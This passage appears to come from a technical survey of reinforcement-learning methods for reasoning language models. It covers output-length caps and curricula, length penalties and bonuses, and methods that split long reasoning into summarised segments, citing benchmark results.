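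A higher final cap does not always help. *FastCuRL* (2025), which also trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model in stages, got its best results with a cap of 16,000 tokens, ahead of 24,000. By the last stage its responses averaged 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, and the model tended to fill the extra room with repetition. Yeo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens on the same number of samples, and the 8,000-token limit worked best. They suggest that a model needs more training to use a larger window. If so, the ranking could change in a longer run.

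Similar schedules can lengthen the model's input instead of its reasoning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) kept the output at 16,000 tokens and raised the input, the source files a model reads before fixing a bug, from 16,000 to 24,000. Starting at 24,000 gave worse final performance, which the paper attributes to the small model's trouble with long inputs.

*Long-MDR* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raised the limit on tool calls in stages for a research agent with a 128,000-token context. When the agent was allowed 75 turns from the start, its early scores were about the same as with 25, and then they declined. In the main run, which raised the limit gradually to 75, scores kept improving. Tang and colleagues argue that a weak agent uses a large turn budget on long runs of useless actions after it has lost track of the task. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the declining run also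 had guidance from a stronger teacher model at a stage when the main run no longer did.

### When a short first stage does harm

*GLM-4.5* (Zeng et al., 2025), the technical report on a family of models for reasoning, coding and agent tasks, reports a contrary finding. The developers trained two copies of a model, one with responses capped at 64,000 tokens from the first update and the other with a cap that rose to 64,000 in stages. The staged run lost accuracy early on as its responses got shorter, and did not fully recover it in the last stage.

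According to the developers, the model had already learned to write 64,000-token responses during supervised training, and the short caps made it unlearn this. They ran the comparison on a smaller experimental model, not on GLM-4.5 itself, and the evidence is a pair of training curves.

This conflicts with the reports in favour of staging less than it seems to. A low cap shortened the traces in both cases. Shortening removed waste, or at least did little harm, in a small model whose long traces were partly repetition, but in a model that had learned to use 64,000 tokens it removed a skill that raised the final test score. A trainer can check which case applies by comparing the planned cap with the lengths the model already writes. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* uses a cap of 16,000 tokens, chosen so that fewer than a tenth of rollouts exceeded it at the start.

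### Shortening the problem

Rather than cut off attempts at long problems, *h1* starts with short problems and joins them into longer ones. It takes questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and puts the answer to one into the wording of the next. In one chain, a babysitter earns 12 dollars an hour and works 50 minutes, which makes 10 dollars. The next problem is about a wallet that costs ten times that amount, and the answer is that the buyer needs 5 more dollars. In the last, someone writes a 5-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the question asks for the number of pages in a year, which is 1,040. The checker grades only this final answer.

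The curriculum run trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Dr. GRPO for 200 updates on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. Three comparison runs used the same compute but trained on single problems only, chains of five only, or an even mix of all five lengths. The table gives accuracy in per cent on test chains of each length.

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
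|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Even mix of one to five | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum, up to two | 85.9 | 56.2 | 28.6 | 12.1 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Curriculum, up to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 |

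The curriculum multiplied accuracy by 1.7 on chains of two, 1.8 on chains of three, and about 2.8 on chains of four and five. It also helped a little on lengths not used in training, with accuracy reaching 2.2 per cent on chains of eight, where the untrained model solved none. Training only on chains of five gave the model too few successes to learn from, as the theory of sparse rewards predicts, and made it worse at chains of that length.

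The result for the even mix is harder to explain. Two-fifths of its prompts were chains of length one or two, which the model solved often enough to learn from, yet accuracy on chains of length two fell from 35 to 13 per cent. Sparse rewards should slow learning on long chains, but they do not explain why accuracy fell on short ones. Something else may have gone wrong in that run, so it is weak evidence that mixing lengths cannot work.

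Chains were also harder than compounding errors alone would make them. The model solved 82.8 per cent of single problems, so if errors were independent it should have solved 68.5 per cent of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1 per cent. *h1* attributes the gap to separate skills, such as keeping track of intermediate values, which single problems never exercise. The run on single problems supports this, since it improved accuracy by four points on those problems but by only two on two-problem chains.

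Dividing each figure in the untrained row by the one before it gives the chance of getting the next link right once the earlier ones are right. That chance is 42 per cent for the second link, 57 for the third, 33 for the fourth and 53 for the fifth. Reliability drops sharply once one answer has to feed into another, but it does not clearly keep falling with depth. Part of the drop may come from the substitution, because a new number can make an easy sum harder.

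The gains carried over unevenly to other tests. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 5.1 to 10.5 per cent, compared with 6.9 for ordinary training on single problems, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 64.2 to 69.2, compared with 66.2. Accuracy on propositional logic puzzles rose from 22.9 to 47.1 per cent, but on geometry puzzles it fell from 3.7 to 2.6. On chains of six to eight problems, the curriculum model outperformed the untrained one even with 128 attempts per problem, which suggests that it had learned solutions the original model would rarely find even with more samples.

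### What the exponential saving assumes

*h1* backs the experiment with a theorem about how many rollouts each update needs. Let $q_j$ be the chance of getting link $j$ right when all the earlier ones are right. A chain of length $h$ succeeds with probability

$$s_h=\prod_{j=1}^{h}q_j .$$

If every $q_j$ starts below some fixed number less than 1, then $s_H$ shrinks exponentially with the full length $H$. The signal-to-noise ratio of an update from $N$ rollouts is proportional to $N s_h$, so a trainer who starts on full-length chains needs a batch that grows exponentially with $H$ to keep that ratio constant.

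The curriculum trains link $k$ only when the earlier links are reliable, and moves on once $q_k$ reaches $1-\varepsilon$. For the final policy to succeed on whole chains with probability $c$, $\varepsilon$ has to be about $\ln(1/c)/H$. Just before the curriculum moves on, nearly every rollout succeeds, so the scarcity of failures limits the signal. The ratio is then proportional to $N\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $1/H$, the batch size $N$ only has to grow in proportion to $H$.

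Suppose that a model starts with a 70 per cent chance of getting each link right, and the goal is to solve half of all full chains. Before training, the model completes about one chain in 1,250 if chains have 20 links, and one in 1.6 million if they have 40. The curriculum needs batch sizes of about 29 and 58 respectively, up to a constant. In this analysis, a process reward for every correct link has the same advantage, but the curriculum doesn't require anyone to label steps.

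The theorem rests on a simplified model of learning, with several strong assumptions:

- One block of weights holds the skill for single problems, and each depth has its own separate block. Training on short chains therefore cannot improve the skill specific to a deeper link.
- The model does not forget earlier links while it learns later ones.
- The gradient for a link does not fade too quickly as that link becomes reliable.
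- Training stays on each depth until the link meets the promotion threshold.

Real weights are not separated like this, but the results in the table roughly fit the idea. If training on chains of two repairs only the second link, accuracy on all longer chains should rise by the same factor as accuracy on chains of two, which was 1.6. The measured factors were 1.4, 1.8 and 1.75. Forgetting was mild, with accuracy on chains of three falling from 40.1 to 36.4 per cent during the last stage. The promotion rule fits worst, because the experiment moved on after a fixed 200 updates and the trained model's probability of getting the later links right was still only about a half to two-thirds, far from 1.

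The theorem also doesn't support staged caps. It requires problems that exist in short and long versions, so that a model can earn rewards at every stage. If a problem takes 20,000 tokens to solve, an 8,000-token cap doesn't make the problem shorter, and the model gets a reward of 0. Word problems and some programming tasks can be joined into longer problems, but there is no obvious way to break a research-level proof into steps with checkable answers.

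*GLM-4.5* instead used a curriculum based on difficulty. Training began with moderate problems, then switched to ones that the model had failed in all of eight attempts but solved at least once in 512. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising after the switch, while it levelled off in a run that stayed with the moderate problems.

### Penalties for long answers

Many trainers want shorter traces for their own sake, since each token costs money in training and again in use. Kimi k1.5's developers trained with long traces first and then transferred the skill to a model that writes short ones, but most methods put length directly into the reward. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* sets out three of them side by side. RLOO-LP pays less for a correct answer when it is long compared with other correct answers to the same prompt:

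$$R=\mathbf 1[\text{correct}]\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L-\text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right).$$

Here $\mathbf 1[\text{correct}]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the length penalty. With $\alpha=0.2$, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.90, one a standard deviation longer gets 0.85, and one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.95. Wrong answers get 0 at any length.

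ALP makes the penalty depend on how easy the prompt is:

$$R=\mathbf 1[\text{correct}]-\beta\,L\,\max\!\left(\text{acc},\tfrac1G\right),$$

where acc is the model's current success rate on that prompt and $G$ is the group size. Take $\beta$ as 0.01 per thousand tokens and groups of eight. A 20,000-token answer then loses 0.2 on a prompt the model always solves, but only 0.025 on one it solves an eighth of the time or less. The floor of $1/G$ has a side effect. If all eight rollouts fail, their rewards still differ by length, so the group is no longer degenerate and teaches the model to fail more briefly.

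DRPO leaves the reward alone and weights the correct answers by

$$\omega=\exp\!\left(\frac{1-L/M}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $M$ is the cap and $\lambda$ is a constant unrelated to PPO's λ. With a cap of 16,000 and $\lambda=1$, a correct 2,000-token answer counts about twice as much as a correct 14,000-token one. The method normalises the weights among the correct answers only, so a long correct answer always gets a positive signal.

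That property matters, as the experiments of Bian and colleagues show. They record the shortest correct answer found so far for each training problem. A correct answer within 10 per cent of that length earns 1, a longer correct answer earns a smaller reward, and a wrong answer earns 0. They tried several values for the smaller reward with a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Reward for a long correct answer | 2024 AIME accuracy | Average tokens |
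|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 1,510 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 2,781 |
| 0.5 (their default) | 28.8% | 5,350 |
| 0.7 | 35.8% | 7,557 |
| Untrained model | 27.9% | 12,019 |

When long correct answers received no reward, the model learned to give short answers that were mostly wrong. The length target makes this worse because it can only get shorter, so one lucky 200-token guess limits the length for that problem for the rest of training.

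With the default setting, average length across five mathematics tests fell by 66 per cent on the small model and 77 per cent on Qwen3-8B, and average accuracy rose by about 5 per cent in relative terms on both. But the baseline models had no further reinforcement learning, so some or all of the accuracy gain may come from the training rather than from the shorter traces. DeepScaleR, which started from the same small model and trained on the same problem set, reached 43.1 per cent on the 2024 AIME, though it trained for several times as many updates as the 300 that Bian and colleagues plot for their main method.

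Uniform penalties also discourage reasoning that the answer needed. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, attribute part of the excess length to the way GRPO assigns credit. In each trace, they found the first sentence at which a program could extract the correct answer, then counted words related to checking before and after that point. Both counts grew during training. For the same prompt, successful rollouts also repeated their answer more often than failed ones. Since all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, needless rechecking gets the same credit as the solution and becomes more common.

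Their remedy is to cut a successful trace shortly after the answer appears, have the model write its final reply from there, and check that the reply is still correct. The shortened copy joins the group with a score of 1, the original gets 0, and wrong rollouts get −1. To avoid penalizing the reasoning that the two versions share, the trainer leaves that part of the original out of the loss. This shortened the traces, mainly after the answer, while maintaining accuracy in mathematics, science questions and programming.

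### An intermediate best length

Most tests of length penalties measure how far traces can shrink before accuracy suffers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* instead looks for the length that gives the best accuracy. The study trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. For each one, it varied only the length-control method and its strength, keeping the problems, the number of updates and the cap the same. Each starting model yielded several versions with different average trace lengths, which the study tested on four mathematics benchmarks and, for one starting model, on two programming benchmarks.

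In many of these settings, accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME, where the best ALP setting scored 24.7 per cent with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while training without a penalty scored 19.5 per cent with more than 12,000. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gap is about one and a half problems on average. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single gap because, with the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, it appeared on all four mathematics tests under three different penalties. With Qwen3-1.7B, however, training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised run.

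The study explains the peak by looking at the whole spread of answers to a problem. It samples many answers, groups the equivalent ones, and calls the largest group the mode. *Mode accuracy* is the share of problems whose most frequent answer is correct. *Mode leakage* is the average share of samples outside the largest group:

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-p_q\right),$$

where $Q$ is the set of problems and $p_q$ is the fraction of samples in the largest group for problem $q$.

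In a hypothetical example, two models each answer the same two problems ten times. The model with short traces gets the first problem right nine times. On the second, it gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once. Its mode accuracy is 50 per cent, and so is its ordinary accuracy, with ten right answers out of 20. The model with long traces gets the first problem right five times and the second four times, and its wrong answers are all different. The right answer is the most frequent one for both problems, so its mode accuracy is 100 per cent, but its ordinary accuracy is 45 per cent. Its leakage is 55 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the model with short traces.

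Mode accuracy kept rising with trace length after ordinary accuracy had stalled. Leakage rose steadily with length in the 4-billion-parameter model. In the two smaller models, it was lowest near the best-scoring length and higher on both sides, since very short traces had not yet settled on any answer. Long traces seem both to help a model find the right answer and to give it more chances to abandon it. A user who takes a majority vote over many samples would prefer longer traces than one who samples once.

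The cap may explain part of the leakage. A model whose test answers average more than 12,000 tokens probably often hit the 16,000-token limit during training, and an attempt that ends without an answer counts as wrong.

### Rewards for long answers

Some trainers pay for length instead. Yeo and colleagues designed their *cosine reward* to stop the collapse they had seen with a plain reward. For a trace of $L$ tokens that ends before the cap $M$,

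$$R=r_M+\tfrac12\,(r_0-r_M)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{M}\right),$$

which moves smoothly from $r_0$ for a very short trace to $r_M$ for one near the cap. Correct and wrong answers have separate values. The reward for a correct answer falls with length, while the penalty for a wrong one shrinks with length, and a trace that hits the cap gets a fixed penalty. The aim is for the model to stop early when it knows the answer and to keep working when it does not. *Learning When to Think* (2025) uses a reward with the same shape, but measures each response's length against the others in its group.

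With the cosine reward, trace length and training accuracy became much steadier, and scores on other tests improved. The reward values strongly affected trace length. When the reward for correct answers rose with length, the traces grew very rapidly. Traces were also longer when the reward for a correct answer was lower relative to the reward for a wrong one.

Such a reward can encourage useless text. With a cap of 16,000 tokens, for example, the reward for a correct answer might fall along a cosine curve from 1 to 0.5 as the trace lengthens, while the penalty for a wrong one shrinks from −0.5 to 0. At 4,000 tokens a correct answer earns 0.93 and a wrong one −0.43. At 12,000 tokens they earn 0.57 and −0.07. Stretching a trace from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens therefore loses 0.35 if the answer is right and gains 0.35 if it is wrong. When the model has less than an even chance of being right, the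 longer trace has a higher expected reward even if the extra text doesn't improve the answer.

Yeo and colleagues saw this. On hard questions the model eventually padded its traces with repetition, and the pressure to do so was strongest when training accuracy was low. A penalty on repeated word sequences reduced the padding, shortened the traces and improved test scores. It worked best when applied to the repeated tokens rather than the whole trace.

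*LenGuard-GPC* (2026), a method for training spatial reasoning, needs a length bonus because another term in its reward adds up over tokens and pushes traces to shrink. If the bonus is flat for any response over a minimum length, many responses can end up just past the minimum and stay underdeveloped, so the method raises the bonus in stages and then holds it constant.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, leave correct answers alone and penalise only wrong answers that are too short:

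$$R_{\text{len}}=-\eta\,\max(0,\;L_{\text{target}}-L)\quad\text{if the answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise.}$$

The target is the length of the untrained model's response to the same prompt plus a fixed increment. With the chosen $\eta$, a wrong answer that falls 3,000 tokens short of the target loses 0.1. A second term subtracts a penalty when the same ten-token sequences recur more than ten times, because the length term alone led to more repetition.

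One argument for rewarding longer traces is that when a model can stop at any token, its chance of reaching a given length falls exponentially with that length. This is true but may not be a limit in practice. If the chance of stopping is one in 10,000 at each token, about 45 per cent of traces still pass 8,000 tokens.

The results are more persuasive than the argument. With Qwen3-4B-Base and a cap of 8,192 tokens, the length reward raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 43.6 to 46.9 per cent with GRPO, and from 49.4 to 53.8 with GSPO. A second stage with a cap of 12,000 tokens raised the GSPO result to 56.3. The length reward also added 2.0 points for an already trained 4-billion-parameter model and 3.0 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Wang and colleagues did not compare the second stage with an equally long run at the original cap, so the last 2.5 points could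 come from the extra training.

The optimal-length study seems to conflict with this result, since it improved the same base model on the same training problems by making its traces shorter. But the two experiments started from different trace lengths. The optimal-length study averaged the loss over all the tokens in a batch and capped answers at 16,000 tokens, and without a penalty the answers grew past 12,000. Wang and colleagues used a cap half as high, and with ordinary GRPO both length and accuracy stalled early. The traces were therefore longer than the best length in the optimal-length study and probably shorter than it in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Both results are consistent with a best length of several thousand tokens for this model, although the two groups tested their models under different settings.

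Rewards for length therefore help most when a model stops too soon on problems it fails, the cap leaves room for longer traces, and the reward also discourages padding. The benefit also depends on the starting model. In a separate experiment by Yeo and colleagues, reinforcement learning with the cosine reward added more than 3 points on MATH-500 for models first trained on long traces, and almost nothing for models first trained on short ones.

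## Training comparisons: several short traces in place of one long one

A cap limits how much a model can reason, and raising it brings back the compute and noise of long rollouts. Another approach is to divide the reasoning into segments of limited length. At the end of each segment, the model carries a short *state* into the next one and drops the rest of the text from its context. The 20,000-token algebra solution might become three segments of about 7,000 tokens. The second would start from a short note that the substitution failed, instead of the pages of work that showed it.

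Splitting one long trace into several short ones can make training more efficient in two ways. A short context reduces the compute needed to generate each token. A separate reward for each segment shortens the distance between a decision and its reward, which makes the gradient less noisy and the reward more informative about each step. Some methods have only one of these advantages.

### Reasoning Cache

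In Reasoning Cache, the method of Wu and colleagues, the model works on a problem in turns:

1. The model reads the problem and the current summary, which is empty at first, and writes a reasoning trace of up to 16,000 tokens.
2. It reads that trace and the old summary, and writes a new summary of one or two paragraphs, with a limit of 2,048 tokens.
3. The program deletes the trace and passes only the new summary to the next turn.

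The last trace gives the final answer. Twelve turns give a total budget of 192,000 tokens, but the model never has more than about 20,000 in its context.

The method relies on models answering better from a summary of an earlier attempt than from scratch. Wu and colleagues had a language model classify the traces that followed a summary. The most common type checked the earlier result, many others tried a new strategy or refined the old one, and very few ignored the summary.

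Training strengthens this ability to reason from a summary. For each problem, the model runs three turns and writes a summary in each. The trainer picks two of the summaries at random and samples eight new traces from each. The checker marks the final answer of every trace, and GRPO compares the eight that share a summary. Each trained rollout therefore has at most 16,000 tokens and its own reward, however much reasoning the summary condenses. The summaries get no gradient because they are part of the prompt.

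Grouping by summary also gives a baseline that accounts for earlier mistakes. If a summary contains a wrong result that the model rarely catches, all eight traces start from it, and their average reflects the lower chance of success.

Three turns cover only 48,000 tokens of reasoning, so Wu and colleagues add a *replay buffer*, a store of summaries from earlier in training. From the second pass through the problems, the model starts from a stored summary, runs three more turns, and replaces the stored summary with the new ones. By the fourth pass, a summary can cover twelve turns that the model never had to generate in a single run. An older version of the model wrote the stored summaries, but this does not cause the usual policy-lag problems because training never adjusts the probability of a summary's tokens.

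Reasoning Cache generates 19 traces per problem, three to produce summaries and 16 to train on, for a total of at most about 304,000 tokens. Ordinary GRPO with eight rollouts of 192,000 tokens would generate about 1.5 million tokens, five times as many. If attention dominated the compute, the ratio would be about 60. Reasoning Cache has no advantage in tokens over eight rollouts of 32,000 tokens, which total 256,000.

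### How much of the gain comes from training

Wu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with a budget of 16,000 tokens. Its accuracy on the November 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament (HMMT) rose from 40 per cent to about 70 per cent when they gave it 512,000 tokens at test time. They also trained the same starting model with ordinary GRPO on single traces of up to 32,000 tokens, for the same number of steps and with the same curriculum. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Turns" means Reasoning Cache at test time, with a budget of 192,000 tokens for the first two tests and 256,000 for the last two.

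| Training | Test-time method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | one trace, 16,000 | 46.0 | 39.8 | 40.9 | 23.3 |
| Ordinary GRPO | one trace, 32,000 | 54.8 | 48.3 | 42.1 | 21.5 |
| None | turns | 59.4 | 56.7 | 46.3 | 29.5 |
| Ordinary GRPO | turns | 66.0 | 60.2 | 53.4 | 33.5 |
| Reasoning Cache | turns | 74.9 | 66.3 | 58.0 | 34.1 |

IMO-AnswerBench consists of rewritten olympiad problems, and FrontierScience of olympiad-style science questions.

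On HMMT, the model trained with Reasoning Cache beats the one trained on long traces by 18 points, but about 12 of these come from the test-time method, in which the model works in turns. When both models use this method, the lead from training is 6.1 points, or about two of the tournament's 30 problems. The lead is 8.9 points on AIME 2025, 4.6 on IMO-AnswerBench, and only 0.6 on FrontierScience. Because it appears on all three mathematics benchmarks, the training probably does help, but by much less than the headline figures.

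With enough training, the ordinary long-trace method can still beat Reasoning Cache on AIME 2025. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a model of the same size that its developers trained specifically for long reasoning, scored 81.3 per cent on that test with one trace of up to 81,000 tokens. It scored lower than Reasoning Cache on the other three tests. Wu and colleagues consider those three less likely to have leaked into training data because they appeared after the starting model.

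Two further results suggest that the extra turns add more than repeated sampling would. On problems that the untrained model had failed in all of 256 attempts, the trained model solved nearly 35 per cent at least once in 16 tries of up to 256,000 tokens each. The untrained model working in turns solved 20 per cent. On IMO-AnswerBench, one run of 256,000 tokens beat a majority vote over 16 traces of 16,000, which use the same total number of tokens.

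The replay buffer helps most when the test budget is large. On AIME 2025, a second stage of training with the buffer added 2.7 points at a test budget of 16,000 tokens and 9.4 at 192,000. Without the buffer, the second stage added about 4 points at 192,000. This may be because the buffer teaches the model to handle the summaries that appear in later turns.

### The Markovian Thinker

*The Markovian Thinker* uses a simpler state. Its method, Delethink, lets the model write up to 8,192 tokens, then clears the context and restarts from the problem, the first hundred tokens of the original trace (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,096 tokens. Each later chunk adds up to 4,096 new tokens, so five chunks allow up to 24,576 tokens in total. The model is not told to summarise, so it has to learn to put whatever it will need into the text just before the cut.

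Delethink gives every chunk the same reward, based on the final answer. The gradient therefore sums over all the tokens of the trace, and its noise should grow with total length, as it does when training on one long trace. Delethink reduces the compute needed for long rollouts but doesn't make their rewards more informative.

Delethink saves much more compute when traces are longer. At a budget of 24,000 tokens, a training step took 215 seconds with Delethink and 248.5 with one long trace, a saving of 13 per cent. Generation was 40 seconds faster, but the backward pass was 10 seconds slower because the network processes the carried-over tokens twice. At an average of 94,000 tokens per trace, *The Markovian Thinker* estimates 7 months of H100 time with Delethink and 27 with ordinary training.

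The paper describes this compute as linear in the length of reasoning, which is true for a fixed number of rollouts. But a noisier gradient needs more rollouts. With those included, total compute would grow with the square of the length, and for ordinary training it would grow with nearly the cube.

The training comparison started from the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepScaleR used and ran for 1,000 steps. Delethink matched or slightly beat ordinary training with the same 24,000-token budget on three mathematics competitions, and roughly matched it on science questions and programming. Ordinary training with a cap of 8,000 tokens scored 5.5 points lower than Delethink, so the extra reasoning helped even though Delethink's model never had more than about 8,000 tokens of it in context.

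When given more tokens than in training, the model trained on long traces stopped improving at about 24,000 tokens, while the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000. As with Reasoning Cache, much of this difference comes from how the model generates text at test time. When the researchers ran the long-trace model in chunks, its accuracy rose by nearly 4 per cent, almost as much as it had gained from reinforcement learning. They suggest that a model trained to finish within 24,000 tokens keeps reasoning when its context never grows that long. The gain disappeared with chunks of 16,000 tokens.

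The Delethink model then trained for 150 more steps on harder problems, with a budget of 96,000 tokens. It reached 49 per cent on the 2024 AIME, with solutions averaging 36,000 tokens. There is no ordinary run for comparison, because training on single traces of that length required more compute than was available.

Wu and colleagues tested Delethink on their own starting model, without Delethink training, and found that its accuracy levelled off near that of a single trace, while Reasoning Cache kept improving. One reason is that Delethink ends when the model gives an answer, whereas Reasoning Cache starts another turn and often checks the answer. The test therefore does not show which method trains better.

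### A reward for each segment

*Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) scores intermediate text by its own quality, which neither method above does. It applies this to report writing, where each part of the output can be judged separately. The model writes a report paragraph by paragraph from an outline. At each paragraph, the trainer samples eight candidates that continue the same text. A separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each candidate three scores from 0 to 5, for following the outline, fitting the preceding text and addressing the question. The reward is the average of the three scores, and GRPO compares the eight candidates with one another.

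This method shortens the distance to the reward but not the context, because all the earlier text stays in it. Xu and colleagues found that, compared with GRPO using a single score for the whole report, segment rewards raised the overall score on DeepResearch Bench, a test of long research reports, from 33.4 to 35.6 for Qwen3-8B and from 36.0 to 38.8 for Qwen3-32B. Each step took 52.8 seconds instead of 45.2, but the smaller model reached its target in 300 steps, while training with a single score was still unstable after 450.

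The model that supplied the training rewards also graded the test reports, so some of the gain could come from learning what that model scores highly. Two checks make it less likely that this explains the whole gain. A different automatic grader ranked the methods in the same order. Human readers, who ranked three reports at a time, gave reports an average rank of 1.84 after training on segment rewards, 2.41 after training on whole-report scores, and 2.72 with no training.

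Xu and colleagues attribute the problem with a single score to interference, meaning that each paragraph's update also depends on the rewards of all the others. This combines two effects. Leaving out the rewards of earlier paragraphs only removes noise, but a paragraph can affect later rewards, so leaving those out changes what the model learns to do. Suppose the model writes a good introduction but promises a comparison in it that the outline has no room for. The introduction keeps its high score, and a later paragraph is penalized for not fitting.

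Scores also varied with the number of segments. Qwen3-8B scored 34.3 with two segments, 37.0 with six and 33.2 with eight. Xu and colleagues attribute the peak to a trade-off between sparse rewards and a loss of coherence. The drop from six to eight is larger than the method's gain over a single score, which suggests either that the method is sensitive to the number of segments or that results vary a lot between runs.

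### A planner and an executor

A step of mathematical reasoning is harder to score than a paragraph, because its value depends on whether it leads to the right answer. Xiong and colleagues estimate that value by sampling. Their model alternates between a *planner*, which writes a short description of the next step, such as the subgoal and whether to derive or check something, and an *executor*, which writes out the step in full. The executor is the base model, and the planner is a small add-on to its weights. The planner reads only earlier descriptions and summaries, so its text is 10 to 20 per cent as long as the executor's. The executor reads everything so far, so only planning uses a shorter context.

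To assign credit, the trainer picks four points in a solution and samples two candidate steps at each. It then generates eight continuations from each candidate, often with a smaller model, and estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. If $g$ is that chance, the value of a step is

$$U=\log g_{\text{after}}-\log g_{\text{before}}.$$

The two candidates form a training pair if their values differ by more than 0.4, which means one is about 1.5 times as likely as the other to lead to success. Training then uses Step-DPO, a form of *direct preference optimisation*, which raises the probability of the better step relative to the worse one. Because Step-DPO replaces the policy gradient, the theory of gradient variance does not directly apply.

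Eight continuations give a rough estimate of how often a step leads to the right answer. If the trainer counted successes, two steps that each had a 50% chance of leading to the right answer would differ by the required margin in about half of all cases. Either step is equally likely to score higher, so these pairs add noise rather than a consistent error.

The table shows average accuracy over four tests in mathematics, science and logic. All three methods used the same training data and started from models already trained on a stronger model's solutions.

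| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reward for the final answer | 48.4 | 59.9 | 60.0 |
| Step-DPO, no planner | 47.8 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Step-DPO, planner and executor | 54.2 | 66.2 | 66.1 |

Without the planner, credit for single steps did no better than one reward for the final answer. This is surprising if sparse rewards are the main obstacle, though the cap was 8,192 tokens, and sparse rewards may not yet do much harm at that length. The planner added about six points. Preferences between steps still mattered with the planner, since the Llama model reached only 55.3 when training compared whole solutions instead. Equal data also does not mean equal compute, because each training problem needs 64 continuations, though the small model reduces the compute they take.

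### Training only the last segment

*Traverse* (Ma, Aster and colleagues, 2026) trained a web-search agent that can run for up to 512 turns with a context of 256,000 tokens. The agent decides when to reset its context. It calls a memory tool, writes down the evidence and failed guesses worth keeping, and continues from the question and that memory. The resets split a run into segments, but the whole run gets one reward for the final answer.

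The obvious approach is to give every segment the run's advantage, as Delethink does with its chunks. Ma and colleagues point to two problems with this. A run can succeed because its last reset cleared away misleading evidence, and sharing the reward then also credits the search that found that evidence. Runs with many resets also count for more if the trainer averages over segments. In a group of eight runs where one has five segments and the others have one each, that run would supply 5 of the 12 training samples, or 42 per cent of the update instead of 12.5 per cent.

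Their solution is to train on only the last segment. They compared this with two ways of training on all segments, one of which gave every run the same total weight. The table gives accuracy on 185 questions from BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, and the score for individual items on WideSearch, which asks agents to collect many facts at once.

| Training | BrowseComp subset | WideSearch |
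|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a stronger model only | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| All segments | 51.7 | 66.2 |
| All segments, equal weight per run | 57.8 | 59.5 |
| Last segment only | 65.2 | 71.1 |

When training covered all segments, the agent's accuracy first improved and then collapsed. The agent called the memory tool later and later, until it almost stopped using it and ran out of context. When each run had equal weight, the agent instead reset its context earlier and earlier and repeated the same searches. Training on only the last segment avoided both failures and scored highest on both tests. The harm from sharing the reward across segments was less consistent, since training on all segments beat imitation alone on WideSearch.

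Training on only the last segment leaves out part of the gradient. The agent decides when to reset and what to write in its memory at the end of earlier segments, so training never directly rewards a good memory. It affects resets only indirectly. If the agent runs out of context without resetting, that segment becomes the last, and the penalty for failure makes the agent less likely to continue without a reset. This may be enough to preserve a habit that the agent has already learned by imitation, but it seems a weak way to teach one from scratch.

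Delethink trains stably with one reward shared across all its chunks, which seems to conflict with these results. In the main run, its traces had at most five chunks and 24,000 tokens, and the program chose where to cut them. The search agent's runs could be far longer, and the agent chose its own cuts, so a noisy reward could disrupt that choice. Either difference could explain the conflict, but no experiment has tested them separately.

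### What the carried text leaves out

Every method that clears the context risks losing something the model needs later. For mathematics, the loss is often small. Wu and colleagues tested summaries with different amounts of detail and found that accuracy was poor when they held only the answer and best when they ran to two paragraphs or more. Summaries also worked better than keeping the whole previous trace. On HMMT, the untrained model reached 50.0 per cent by refining its full previous trace and 56.7 per cent by working from summaries. After training with each method, the figures were 61.3 and 66.3 per cent. A full trace contains more information, but it makes the context longer than the model is used to and includes text that can distract it.

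With Delethink, untrained distilled models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters did about equally well whether they carried over 1,000 or 7,000 tokens from each 8,000-token chunk. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which can read far longer contexts and tends to write longer traces, did better on competition mathematics and programming when it carried over more tokens. The right number of tokens to carry over therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

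Segments can also be too short to produce anything useful to the next one. Reasoning Cache worked equally well with traces of 16,000 and 8,000 tokens but clearly worse with 4,000, which cut off many traces before they reached an answer. The summaries then recorded only shallow progress, and the model tended to start again. Delethink trained almost as well with chunks of 4,000 tokens as with 8,000. With 2,000, it started from a much lower accuracy and stayed behind, although training still lifted it above the untrained model.

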